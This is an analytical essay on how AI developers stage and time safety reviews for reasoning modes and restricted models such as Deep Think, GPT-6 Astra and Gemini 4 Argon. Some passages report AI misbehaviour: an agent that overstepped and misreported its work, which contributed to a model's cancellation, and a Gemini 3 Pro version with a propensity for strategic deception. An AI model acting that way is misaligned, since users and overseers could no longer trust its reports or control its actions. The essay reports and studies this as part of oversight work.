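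Releasing the base model and holding back the mode delays only the part the company is unsure about. When Google did this in November 2025, most customers lost little. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% and Deep Think 41.0%, according to Pichai's announcement. Releasing them separately makes sense only if the base model is safe enough when customers run it many times and combine the answers. Telling subscribers to expect the mode "in the coming weeks" also creates a deadline, so staff who want more time have to ask for a second delay.

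Admitting trusted testers gives the company information it can't get from its own staff, while a leak or an accident affects few people. But the company has to choose testers who will attack the mode, because mathematicians who use it for their work will find out a lot about its proofs and very little about its safeguards.

If a system is good at hacking, the company can release it to vetted defenders first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use new capabilities to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get the same capabilities. There is some evidence that this works. AFP reported Google's claim that early testers of Gemini 4 Argon, a whole model rather than a mode, found a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal information and that other advanced models had missed.

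But a flaw stays dangerous until hospitals install the repair. If that takes two months and the defenders' head start lasts two weeks, attackers still have six weeks to exploit it. Vetting also favours large organisations that can fill in the forms and supply a security team, while a small clinic may have weaker systems and no chance of approval.

A company can also offer one model under two sets of safeguards, as OpenAI planned with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a whole model rather than a reasoning mode. Researchers can then work without filters meant for criminals, and everyone else can still use the model for ordinary work. However, the company has to test two products, and thieves have a strong reason to break into the researchers' accounts.

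Cancelling is the most expensive choice, but sometimes it is the only one that addresses the problem. Vetting users reduces misuse, but it doesn't stop an agent from overstepping while it works for an honest user. That behavior was one reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was an entire model rather than a tier. According to thezvi, Sam Altman told CNBC that this was the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He had a point, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. It is much harder for a company to cancel a product that its customers would love if the harm would fall only on other people.

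Competition affects how long companies are willing to wait. In the same post, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which he considered clearly ahead at the time, should hold back its next top models until about the end of 2026 unless a rival caught up. A company that is behind is more tempted to decide that the same evidence is enough to justify a release.

### How Google staged Deep Think

Google announced the first version of Deep Think, a mode that considers several hypotheses, in May 2025 as an experimental addition to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google unveils Gemini 2.5 upgrades for reasoning & security* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the company was taking extra time for more safety evaluations and advice from safety experts because the mode was "defining the frontier". Trusted testers would get it first, through the API. Google singled out Deep Think for this further review, but in the same announcements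 it gave developers control over the ordinary 2.5 Pro's thinking budget, which determines how long the model thinks.

Google released Deep Think to Ultra subscribers on 1 August. By then the review had produced the early warning on weapons knowledge, and Google had added safeguards and written a safety case. This is the best evidence that a Deep Think hold served a safety purpose, because the company said it would do extra tests, published an account of them, and changed the product in response. It doesn't prove that the tests took all the time between May and August.

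Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 but held back its Deep Think mode for further safety evaluation, even though it said Gemini 3 had undergone the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any of its models. When the review ended in December, Google released the mode only to subscribers on Ultra, its most expensive plan.

Google handled the February 2026 upgrade differently, making it available to Ultra subscribers on the day it was announced. The announcement mentions no hold, safety testing or model card. It does mention early testers, but its examples are of people using the mode for research, such as a Rutgers University mathematician who found a logical flaw in a technical paper.

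The upgrade was a bigger step than the original mode, for which Google had asked for extra time. It raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools from 41.0% to 48.4%, a gain of 7.4 points, while the original mode had scored 3.5 points above Gemini 3 Pro. Google also reported gold-medal-level results on the written part of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. The improvement in chemistry is a good reason to repeat the weapons tests, since the previous version had triggered a warning, although solving Olympiad problems is very different from making a weapon.

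Google may have repeated the tests. The public can see a hold only when a company announces a product before releasing it, so a company that tests quietly for two months and then announces looks the same from outside as one that doesn't test at all. Google could have settled the matter with a paragraph in the announcement saying which tests it had rerun, or why the old results still applied.

API access was narrower. Google offered it for the first time, but only to selected researchers, engineers and businesses, who had to apply. An API lets customers send large numbers of requests by program, which is useful to both laboratories and attackers and takes a lot of computing capacity. Google didn't explain in the announcement which of these factors mattered.

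### Three restricted models

The restricted releases of 2026 that drew the most attention were of whole models rather than modes, and their developers limited access in different ways.

Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview. At the end of September 2026, the model was still available only to a small number of trusted organisations, although the company had released other Mythos models to the public by June. This approach is simple to explain, but it excludes almost everyone, including people who would have used the model for harmless tasks such as writing letters.

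OpenAI put more weight on restricting what the model did. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's critical cyber level, and paused work on the model until it met stricter security controls. OpenAI then sold Astra widely and relied on refusals and monitoring. Far more people benefit this way, but the safeguards have to work against anyone who can open an account.

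Google first restricted who could use Gemini 4 Argon and soon relied more on safeguards. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, on 30 September Google gave the model to members of its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it. Google's safety report lists Fairwind among the company's safeguards, alongside monitoring and account enforcement.

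Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers and to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans. Google titled its page about the release "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* points out that free users still couldn't use it. Google had trained Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, so it could widen access without giving the public every capability that Fairwind members had. Still, anyone judging whether two weeks was long enough would want to know what Google learned from the defenders in that time, and whether it changed anything.

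Access restrictions also depend on nobody stealing the model. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google had tightened its security requirements for three kinds of dangerous capability a week before it announced Argon.

### Why a company might hold back a tier

Because "more safety testing" is a respectable reason for a delay, a company might give it when it has other reasons. The table lists evidence that could help distinguish between the likely explanations.

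| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | The mode does worse than the base model on dangerous-capability tests | The company releases a stronger version without a review |
| Unfinished safeguards | The company names a weakness, repairs it and retests before release | The safeguards are the same at release as when the hold began |
| Scarce computing capacity | Waiting lists and tight usage limits ease when new computers arrive | Discounts encourage heavy use |
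| Price | The tier stays on expensive plans after the review ends | Cheaper plans get it as soon as the review ends |
| Publicity | Impressive scores come out early and safety results never do | The company publishes what it found, including the unflattering parts |

The evidence that 2.5 Deep Think posed a higher risk is fairly strong. Google also added some safeguards before release, which suggests they were unfinished. The evidence for Gemini 3 Deep Think is weaker, and consists mainly of Google's statement and its use of safety testers. The February upgrade is some evidence against a rule that every stronger version gets extra time, unless Google did the testing before the announcement.

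Limited computing capacity could well be the reason a company holds back any reasoning mode. Suppose a mode uses thirty times as much computation per answer as the base model. If customers switch to it for 1% of their requests, the company needs 29% more computing. If they switch for 10%, it needs nearly four times as much as before. A company could therefore want to expand access gradually even after finishing every safety test.

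Safety work can cause a shortage of computing capacity. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. At that rate, a company with enough computers to serve 1,200 customers without monitoring could serve 1,000 with it. The company could truthfully attribute the resulting delay to either safety or capacity.

Google's prices for Argon suggest that it wasn't desperately short of computers by mid-October. It offered the model to developers at half the later price until the end of November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, and companies don't usually hold a sale when the shelves are empty. (They might if they wanted customers badly enough to lose money on them.)

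Price is the best explanation for why Google limited Deep Think to Ultra subscribers after each review. The safety reviews were meant to determine whether the mode was fit for general release, and nothing in their findings required an Ultra subscription. Deep Think was expensive to run, and Google wanted to sell the Ultra plan, so including the mode in that plan helped Google manage the cost and attract subscribers.

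Publicity can explain why Google announced Deep Think before it was ready. While only safety testers could use the mode, the company published an ARC-AGI-2 score that it called unprecedented, and it got credit for the result weeks before any subscriber could check it. But publicity doesn't explain why the release came late, because Google could have published the score and earned subscription revenue from the mode on the same day.

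Google may also have restricted Argon's launch because the product wasn't good enough. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) recounts that the launch followed a long gap, during which a major model Pichai had promised for June never came out. It also cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate. If Google was using the two weeks to improve the model, the October version would differ from the September one in its ordinary abilities. If it was finishing the safeguards, the differences would be mostly in refusals and monitoring. A dated list of changes would show which it was doing.

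### Why a subscription price is not a safety check

A high price reduces the number of people who can misuse a mode, and payment records help the company find and close abusive accounts. But a high price doesn't keep out attackers who can afford it, and some can.

Suppose ten million people use a free service and a hundred of them are criminals. The company moves its strongest mode to a $250 plan, and 99% of the ordinary users don't subscribe, leaving about 100,000 who do. A gang that expects to extort half a million dollars from a hospital won't be put off by $250. If fifty of the criminals subscribe, their share of the mode's users rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,000. Having fewer accounts to watch is a real advantage if the company watches them.

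Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Google's Ultra plan cost $250 a month when Deep Think first came out. By October 2026 it started at $100, and Pro subscribers could get Argon for $20. If the higher price had been keeping dangerous people out, a discount offered for commercial reasons could have let them in.

Vetting like Google's for Fairwind covers who the users are and what they plan to do. It can fail too, but that is at least the relevant information to check.

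### What the base model's release can add

If the base model and the reasoning mode share some safeguards, releasing the base model first gives the company evidence for its review of the mode. Suppose one customer request in a million happens to get past the misuse classifier in a certain way. Twenty testers who each send 500 ordinary requests a week would need about two years to find it. On a public service with ten million requests a day, it would happen about ten times on the first day. Skilled testers do much better than chance, but they also tend to try what has worked for them before.

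The company can then fix the classifier before the mode depends on it. It also learns how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, which is hard to estimate from invented examples.

Failed attempts at misuse also show reviewers what to test. If people who try to get the base model's help to break into a computer system keep giving up at the same point because its commands don't work there, reviewers can test that point on the reasoning mode with its full thinking budget. If the mode gets past it, reviewers can no longer rely much on the base model's good record to judge the risk of that kind of attack.

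Use of the base model can't reveal behavior that occurs only when a system thinks for an hour or runs many lines of thought. The base model also has to pass its own review first, because the public shouldn't be used to test an unreviewed model. The company then needs enough time between the two releases to study the evidence and act on it. If it fixes the reasoning mode's launch date in advance, it may find a problem and have no time to address it.

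## How long the review takes

"How long did the safety review take?" can refer to four different lengths of time. Suppose a company tests a reasoning mode from 2 February to 20 March and gives outside testers access for 10 of those days. It had planned to launch on 1 March, but it publicly announces the mode on 10 March and makes it generally available on 24 March. Testing took 46 days, outside testers had access for 10 days, the launch came 23 days later than planned, and general release came 14 days after the announcement.

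The public usually sees only the time between announcement and release, which was 14 days in this case. If the company had announced nothing until 24 March, that interval would have been zero, but the tests would have been the same.

Safety testing delayed the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a whole model rather than a mode, though outsiders couldn't see the delay at the time. In February 2025, shortly before launch, members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. He told them to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. Amodei was closing a large investment round that month and described the decision as painful.

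### Six intervals from announcement to release

In the table below, "general release" means that anyone who pays for the right plan can use the system. The last four systems are whole models rather than held-back modes, so they serve only as comparisons with Deep Think.

| System | First statement counted | Limited release | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (mode) | 20 May 2025 | Trusted testers, before August | 1 August 2025 | 73 days |
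| Gemini 3 Deep Think (mode) | 18 November 2025 | Safety testers, before December | 4 December 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI o3 (whole model) | 20 December 2024 | Outside testers, before April | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos (whole models) | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026, Mythos Preview only | June 2026, other Mythos models | 55 to 84 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (whole model) | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | From 4 September 2026, plan by plan | 28 days |
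| Gemini 4 Argon (whole model) | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

Google both tested 2.5 Deep Think for safety and improved it in the 73 days before its release. In August, Google called the released version a significant improvement on the one it had announced in May. It couldn't have finished testing the released version until it had made those improvements.

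The 16-day wait for Gemini 3 Deep Think is easier to interpret because Li's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* and Android Central's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is Google's 'most advanced reasoning feature'* both attribute it to the extra safety testing, and neither mentions further training. But the wait included Thanksgiving and only 11 working days, so Google probably did much of the testing before the announcement or had little left to check.

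Very little of the 117-day wait for o3 can be confidently attributed to safety testing, because OpenAI's product plans and the model also changed during that time. Sam Altman said in February 2025 that the company would not release o3 as a separate product, then reversed the decision in April. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reported that the o3 released in April was a different model from the one it had tested in December.

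Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about two months before it told the public. The Next Web's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei dates the models to February 2026 and says only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them until June, about four months later, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. The interval in the table starts in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted, and the June date applies to other models of the same class.

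A shortage of computing capacity may have lengthened the hold on Mythos. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* says it probably influenced the decision to restrict the model. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software. Its website had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or more than a day of downtime. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't conflict with Amodei's explanation, since the company could have lacked both capacity and safeguards.

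It is debatable when the review of GPT-6 Astra began. On 7 August OpenAI warned a news outlet that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its "upcoming model", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes that OpenAI had set no launch date, so nobody outside the company can calculate how late Astra was. In September OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks" while it strengthened and tested protections.

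The review's end date is also unclear. On 3 September, only enterprise customers of OpenAI's cybersecurity platform got Astra, and Altman apologised to subscribers who were still waiting, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Schoon (2026) warned in the full headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'* that readers couldn't use it yet. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans started getting it a day after the enterprise customers.

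People on the $20 plan waited a few more days, and got Astra in OpenAI's work and programming tools but not in ordinary chat, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*. The interval for them was therefore longer than the 28 days in the table. Free users did not get Astra. Even customers with an eligible plan weren't told when they would get it, according to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*.

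Google kept testing Argon during the 13 days between its limited and wider releases, Digital Trends reports. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* dates the wider release to 13 October, when Google announced it. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* gives Wednesday the 14th, perhaps because it was already Wednesday in Pakistan, where the newspaper is based. The start of the review is less certain. Google first mentioned Gemini 4 by name in July, in connection with its "most ambitious pre-training run yet," according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Counting from then gives about 12 weeks, but Google was still building the model for part of that time.

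These numbers don't establish a trend, because there are only six of them and companies chose when each count started. The table also leaves out upgrades released on the day they were announced, such as Google's February 2026 upgrade to Deep Think, and releases that were cancelled, which may include the most serious reviews or delays. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro, a whole model, for June 2026, but partners were still testing it in late July, and in September the company announced that it no longer planned to release it.

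Gemini 3.5 Pro is also a rare case in which the public could see a delay, because Google had published its plan. The delay doesn't show how much time went on safety, since partners can test a model for months for other reasons, such as repeated mistakes in spreadsheets.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The best-known claim about review times comes from a Financial Times report published shortly before o3's release. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023, but gave testers only days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and quotes one of them saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

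OpenAI released o3 117 days after announcing it, but people testing the model complained that they had only days to do so. The time between announcement and release is therefore a poor measure of how long the review took.

The contrast between six months and a few days may be somewhat exaggerated, because the figures could measure different things. Six months could be the whole period of testing for GPT-4, and "days" could be the time one group had with one version of o3. Even so, the testers said they had less time and fewer resources than they thought the work needed, and METR complained publicly about its short access to o3.

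The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models but had done so only with older, less capable ones. Fine-tuning here means training a model further on material about a dangerous task, to find out how much a determined attacker could get from it. It requires a specially made dataset and outside experts. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI described what GPT-4o, an earlier model, could do on one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. A company can shorten a review by doing the same work faster or by leaving out the slowest work, and the number of days doesn't show which it did.

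Former staff objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then changed them before release, which one called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint saves time, but if nobody checks the final version, people have to trust the company that the last changes didn't matter.

OpenAI's main defence was that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. More machines can speed up tests that a computer runs and marks, but automation can't shorten the time a chemist needs to try a procedure in a laboratory.

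This describes OpenAI in the spring of 2025, and much has changed since. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI first applied that designation to Astra, more than a year later. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company now wants evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Much of the safety work that once came just before release therefore happens earlier, and a short final review can follow months of monitoring.

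Automation has spread from the tests to the monitoring of training. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In April 2025, developers in the United States had only voluntary commitments. California now requires them to publish what they did, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the review.

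It would be wrong to cite "days" as OpenAI's current practice. OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks, but that time included repairs to the company's own computer systems, so the delay doesn't show that testers had plenty of time.

### What makes a review long

Recruiting experts takes time because few people know enough about, say, nerve agents to judge whether a model's instructions would work. The company has to find them, check that they can be trusted with the answers, and negotiate contracts. Google used seven external specialists and eight of its own for the in-depth weapons exercise on 2.5 Deep Think. A company with a standing panel can recruit once and call the same people for each new mode. If a company starts looking only when the mode is ready, contract negotiations delay the mode.

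Studies of people take longer still. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group the mode, give another group only ordinary tools, and compare how many people in each complete a harmless task that needs similar skills. Chance differences between people are large, so the groups have to be large too. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

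*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose 10% of people succeed without the reasoning mode and 30% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference, the study needs about 59 people in each group, or 118 in all. If each person needs five working days in a laboratory with room for 12, the study takes 50 working days.

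If the mode raises success only from 10% to 20%, the study needs 196 people in each group and takes about 165 working days in the same laboratory, or nearly eight months. Google replaced 2.5 Deep Think after four months, about half that time. The length of such a study helps explain why companies ask specialists to estimate uplift instead of measuring it. A company could shorten the study by renting more laboratories, or start it before the mode is finished by using the base model with a large thinking budget.

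Giving outside evaluators access adds time that the company only partly controls. Evaluators have had anywhere from days to months to test, and a company that wants results by a certain date has to book them before it knows exactly when the mode will be ready.

Fixes are the hardest part to plan because nobody knows beforehand what testers will find. Changing a classifier's threshold might take an afternoon, while retraining the model can take weeks, not counting the retests.

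Stricter security can also slow the testing itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters when they could execute code or reach the internet. It then examined each type of work to decide what could safely resume. On 18 August, many Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the disruption to the review. A model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous to test on ordinary ones, so a company that hasn't built secure test systems in advance may have to delay the safety tests.

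### A schedule in working days

Take a company that has finished its own main tests of a reasoning mode. Outside testers need 20 working days, and the people who decide on the release need three days to read the evidence and meet. If the testers find nothing that needs fixing, the review takes

20 + 3 = 23 working days

If they find a serious weakness on the last day, the company needs ten days to fix it and five to retest:

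20 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 38 working days

Without holidays, that is about 31 calendar days in the first case and 52 in the second. The figures are invented, but they are the right size to compare with the intervals in the table. The 52-day schedule would fit into the 73 days before 2.5 Deep Think's release, with three weeks to spare. Even the 31-day schedule wouldn't fit into the 16 days for Gemini 3 Deep Think. If outside testers had 20 working days with that mode, they must have started before Google announced it.

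#### Tests that run at the same time

Suppose a red team also needs 15 days and a final set of automated tests needs 12. One after another, the three pieces of work would take 47 days. If they all start on the same morning, they take 20, because the company only has to wait for the slowest:

max(20, 15, 12) + 3 = 23 working days

Adding the red team and the automated tests has added no calendar time to the review. Dropping them would save a company money and computing resources, which may be the real reason for doing so, but it wouldn't save time. The red team could take four more days without delaying the release, but ten more would make it the slowest part of the review, at 25 days, and delay the release by five days.

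Commercial pressure will fall first on the slowest test, because shortening it brings the release forward. Cutting outside testing from 20 days to 15 brings the release forward by five days, but cutting it to ten gains nothing more, because the red team still needs 15. The slowest test is likely to be a study of people or the work of outside experts, neither of which a computer can replace.

Running tests at the same time has limits. The red team can't properly attack a classifier that engineers haven't finished, and testers who share the same few computers will slow each other down. The results of one test can also change what other testers should look at.

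#### When the fault turns up

The 38-day figure assumes that testers find the weakness at the end. If they find it on day five, engineers can start on the fix at once, finish on day 15 and retest by day 20. The decision then comes on day 23, the same day as if testers had found no weakness. The outside testers will have spent ten of their days on a version with a known fault and may have to repeat some work, but the review will still be much shorter than 38 days.

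A retest can also fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that testers find a fault on the last day, and a one-in-three chance that each retest turns up another. A company that has found one fault then needs 1.5 rounds of fixing and retesting on average, at 15 days a round. The average length of the review is

23 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 15 ≈ 34 working days

A company that tells subscribers to expect the mode in 23 working days will be late half the time, each time by at least three weeks. It can plan for 38 days and sometimes finish early, or wait until testing is over to announce a date. Because the purpose of a review is to find things to fix, it shouldn't treat 23 days as the normal length and every fix as an unexpected delay.

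### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next models, which it had planned to start in November, until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The delay could not have been a release review, because the models didn't exist yet.

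Anthropic planned to use the time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said that no single incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied in January, WPXI reports. The decision was at least five weeks old when he spoke, since Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had mentioned a delay to pretraining of "more than a month", according to Tech Trenches, which doubts that anyone outside the company could verify the delay.

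Amodei's essay also covers the hold on releases while Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers. That hold has no stated length. Some news coverage confused it with the pretraining schedule. Constantin (2026) gives the pretraining dates correctly in the text of *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, but according to the summary above it, the next model "will wait until January." Anthropic hopes to start pretraining in January, and the finished model will come later, after the rest of its training and its own safety review.

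Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains the six weeks in the article, separately from the release pause in the headline. A reader who saw only the headline and had heard "six weeks" elsewhere could easily conclude that Anthropic was holding a finished model for a six-week safety check. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* distinguishes the postponed launches from the delayed training.

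If every later stage takes as long as planned, the release will come six weeks later. But some of the security and alignment work might have held up the model later anyway, in which case doing it now delays the release by less than six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

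#### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a new frontier model and letting researchers use it to develop more capable successors. This wait is not a review period, and safety, security and alignment research are exempt from it. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait might grow longer. He had reason to start with the development of more capable models, since Anthropic had said only weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

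Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier developer. Like the 14-day rule, the proposal is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. It governs how a developer uses a model in its own research. The 14-day rule, as Anthropic describes it, wouldn't stop the company from selling a model during the wait, and a company could also finish the wait months before releasing anything.

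The wait slows research more when a company trains new frontier models more often. If a company trains one every 120 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait takes up about 12% of the time between models, while the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days takes up half to three-quarters. The law would therefore restrict research far more than Anthropic's rule does.

The longer wait would also leave time for a proper review before the model started work on its successor. The schedule above takes 38 working days, or 52 calendar days, which fits within 60. Fourteen calendar days contain only ten working days, half of what the outside testers in that schedule need.

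## How outside observers judge a staged release

Most people judging whether a company properly reviewed a reasoning mode can't see the company's internal review. They rely on the model card, launch post, safety framework, and whatever journalists and outside testers have written. These sources are enough to answer some useful questions, provided the reader asks about the mode itself and not only the model it runs on.

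### Seven questions for public documents

A reader can mark each item as "shown", "claimed" or "absent". An item is shown if the company published something specific enough to check, such as a score, a date or a tester's name. It is claimed if the company only asserted it. It is absent if the documents contain nothing about it, though the company may still have done the work.

1. Did the company test the held tier separately? Look for scores under the mode's own name, next to the base model's. Relying on the base model's tests can be acceptable, but then the company should give the thinking budget it used for them.
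2. Did it test the mode at its full thinking budget? Look for tokens, hours, cost or attempts per task, and compare them with what customers can buy. Budgets can also change after release. Tech Trenches recalls that in spring 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, for about five weeks, and announced it only in a notice inside the product. A company could raise a budget just as quietly.
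3. Did it test the version it released? If it tested an earlier one, look for a list of what it rechecked at the end.
4. Did the card appear by release day? Companies edit their cards, so it helps to save a copy on the day and compare it with later ones.
5. Did the company name its outside testers and their terms of access? The terms that matter most are the time they had, the version they got, whether its safeguards were off, and whether they could publish.
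6. Did the results change anything? A repaired classifier, a new safeguard or a narrower release would count.
7. Who could have refused the release? Look for a named person or body with the power to say no.

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to an early one weakens the answers that follow. For example, a respected tester with a month of access can tell us little about a reasoning mode if the company let them test only the base model.

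### Gemini 3 Deep Think, line by line

Google covered the mode in the base model's card, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). Two sentences in the card deal with the mode's safety, one on ordinary content safety and one on dangerous capabilities. Both report results "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment".

| Question | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tested separately? | Claimed | Google reports consistent results but gives no scores for the mode |
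| Full thinking budget? | Absent | The card gives no tokens, hours or attempts for the mode |
| Released version? | Absent | The card doesn't identify the version of the mode that Google tested |
| Card by release day? | Claimed | The card carries the date November 2025, before the mode's release on 4 December, but the sentences about the mode have no date of their own |
| Outsiders named, with terms? | Absent | Google promised "safety testers" access to the mode but did not identify them or their terms |
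| Results changed anything? | Absent | Google reports no repair or added safeguard for the mode |
| Who could refuse? | Absent | The card mentions ethics and safety reviews but names no deciding body |

"Consistent" could mean that the mode scored the same as the base model, or that it scored higher but stayed below the same thresholds. In the cyber tests, for example, the base model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set, so the mode could beat it by only one. The base model solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set that simulates whole attacks, and the mode would have to complete an entire attack to score at all. If the mode had completed one or two, Google could still have judged it below the capability threshold and called the results consistent.

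The card's date also may not show when the passages about Deep Think were added. Google writes that Gemini 3 Pro "now features" Deep Think and refers to an "original" assessment. This wording suggests that someone added the passages later, perhaps on the day of the mode's release or weeks afterwards.

Outside testers are easier to identify for the base model because Pichai's launch announcement named several. But Google's safety framework report attributes findings only to "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't match the findings to the names. The evaluators tested a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. One group found that this version had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's specialists thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at understanding its situation. It would be useful to know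 whether a mode that thinks for much longer was equally poor at both.

The 2.5 edition of Deep Think does much better on the same seven questions, earning "shown" for four of them. Google published a separate model card for it on release day, with its own scores and a list of added safeguards, and named the council that made the release decision. Google may have disclosed more in August because it had a warning to explain then and nothing new to explain in December. But it could also have published the numbers behind the reassuring December result by adding one column to a table.

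#### A warning that disappeared

Google followed up the weapons warning on 2.5 Deep Think and concluded that the mode had not reached the capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro didn't set off even the lower alert, although it scored higher than 2.5 Deep Think on a set of biology tests, with a notable gain on multi-step genetics problems. An observer who compared only the two outcomes, without these scores, would think that the newer model knew less about weapons.

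Google had changed its safety framework in between. Version 3.0 came out on 22 September 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, eight weeks before Gemini 3. Google describes the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". This may be an improvement, but thezvi, in *Gemini 3*, worries that Google now relies on its models lacking practical laboratory know-how, without a good plan for noticing when they acquire it.

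#### The February upgrade

Google released the stronger version of Deep Think in February 2026 without publishing safety results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by thezvi, recounts the exchange that followed. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked publicly whether he had missed the system card. Google corrected its first statement, then said that its framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share them shortly.

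Google DeepMind had a separate document for the upgrade, *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*. Its stated scope is benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, code, physics and chemistry, so the title could easily mislead a reader looking for safety tests.

Google DeepMind published the safety results later that month in a card for the new base model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The upgraded mode turned out to run on that model, which Google had fully evaluated, "focusing on Deep Think mode". On AI research tasks it scored 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where a human-written solution scores 1. It solved three situational awareness challenges almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently, but was erratic on the others.

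Google tested the model's cyberattack capability with and without the mode. After accounting for the extra computation, the mode did considerably worse, and even at high levels of computation it showed no sign of higher capability. Readers of the 2025 documents would have wanted this direct comparison, and the result is good news, although Google describes it without giving scores. thezvi was glad that the tests existed but called the short summaries "rather unacceptable" for a frontier model.

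The episode also revived the argument that a reasoning mode doesn't need its own model card because customers can already buy more computation. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wanted companies to measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation and good supporting software. If Google had done that for the base model, he argued, releasing the mode would probably have made little difference to safety.

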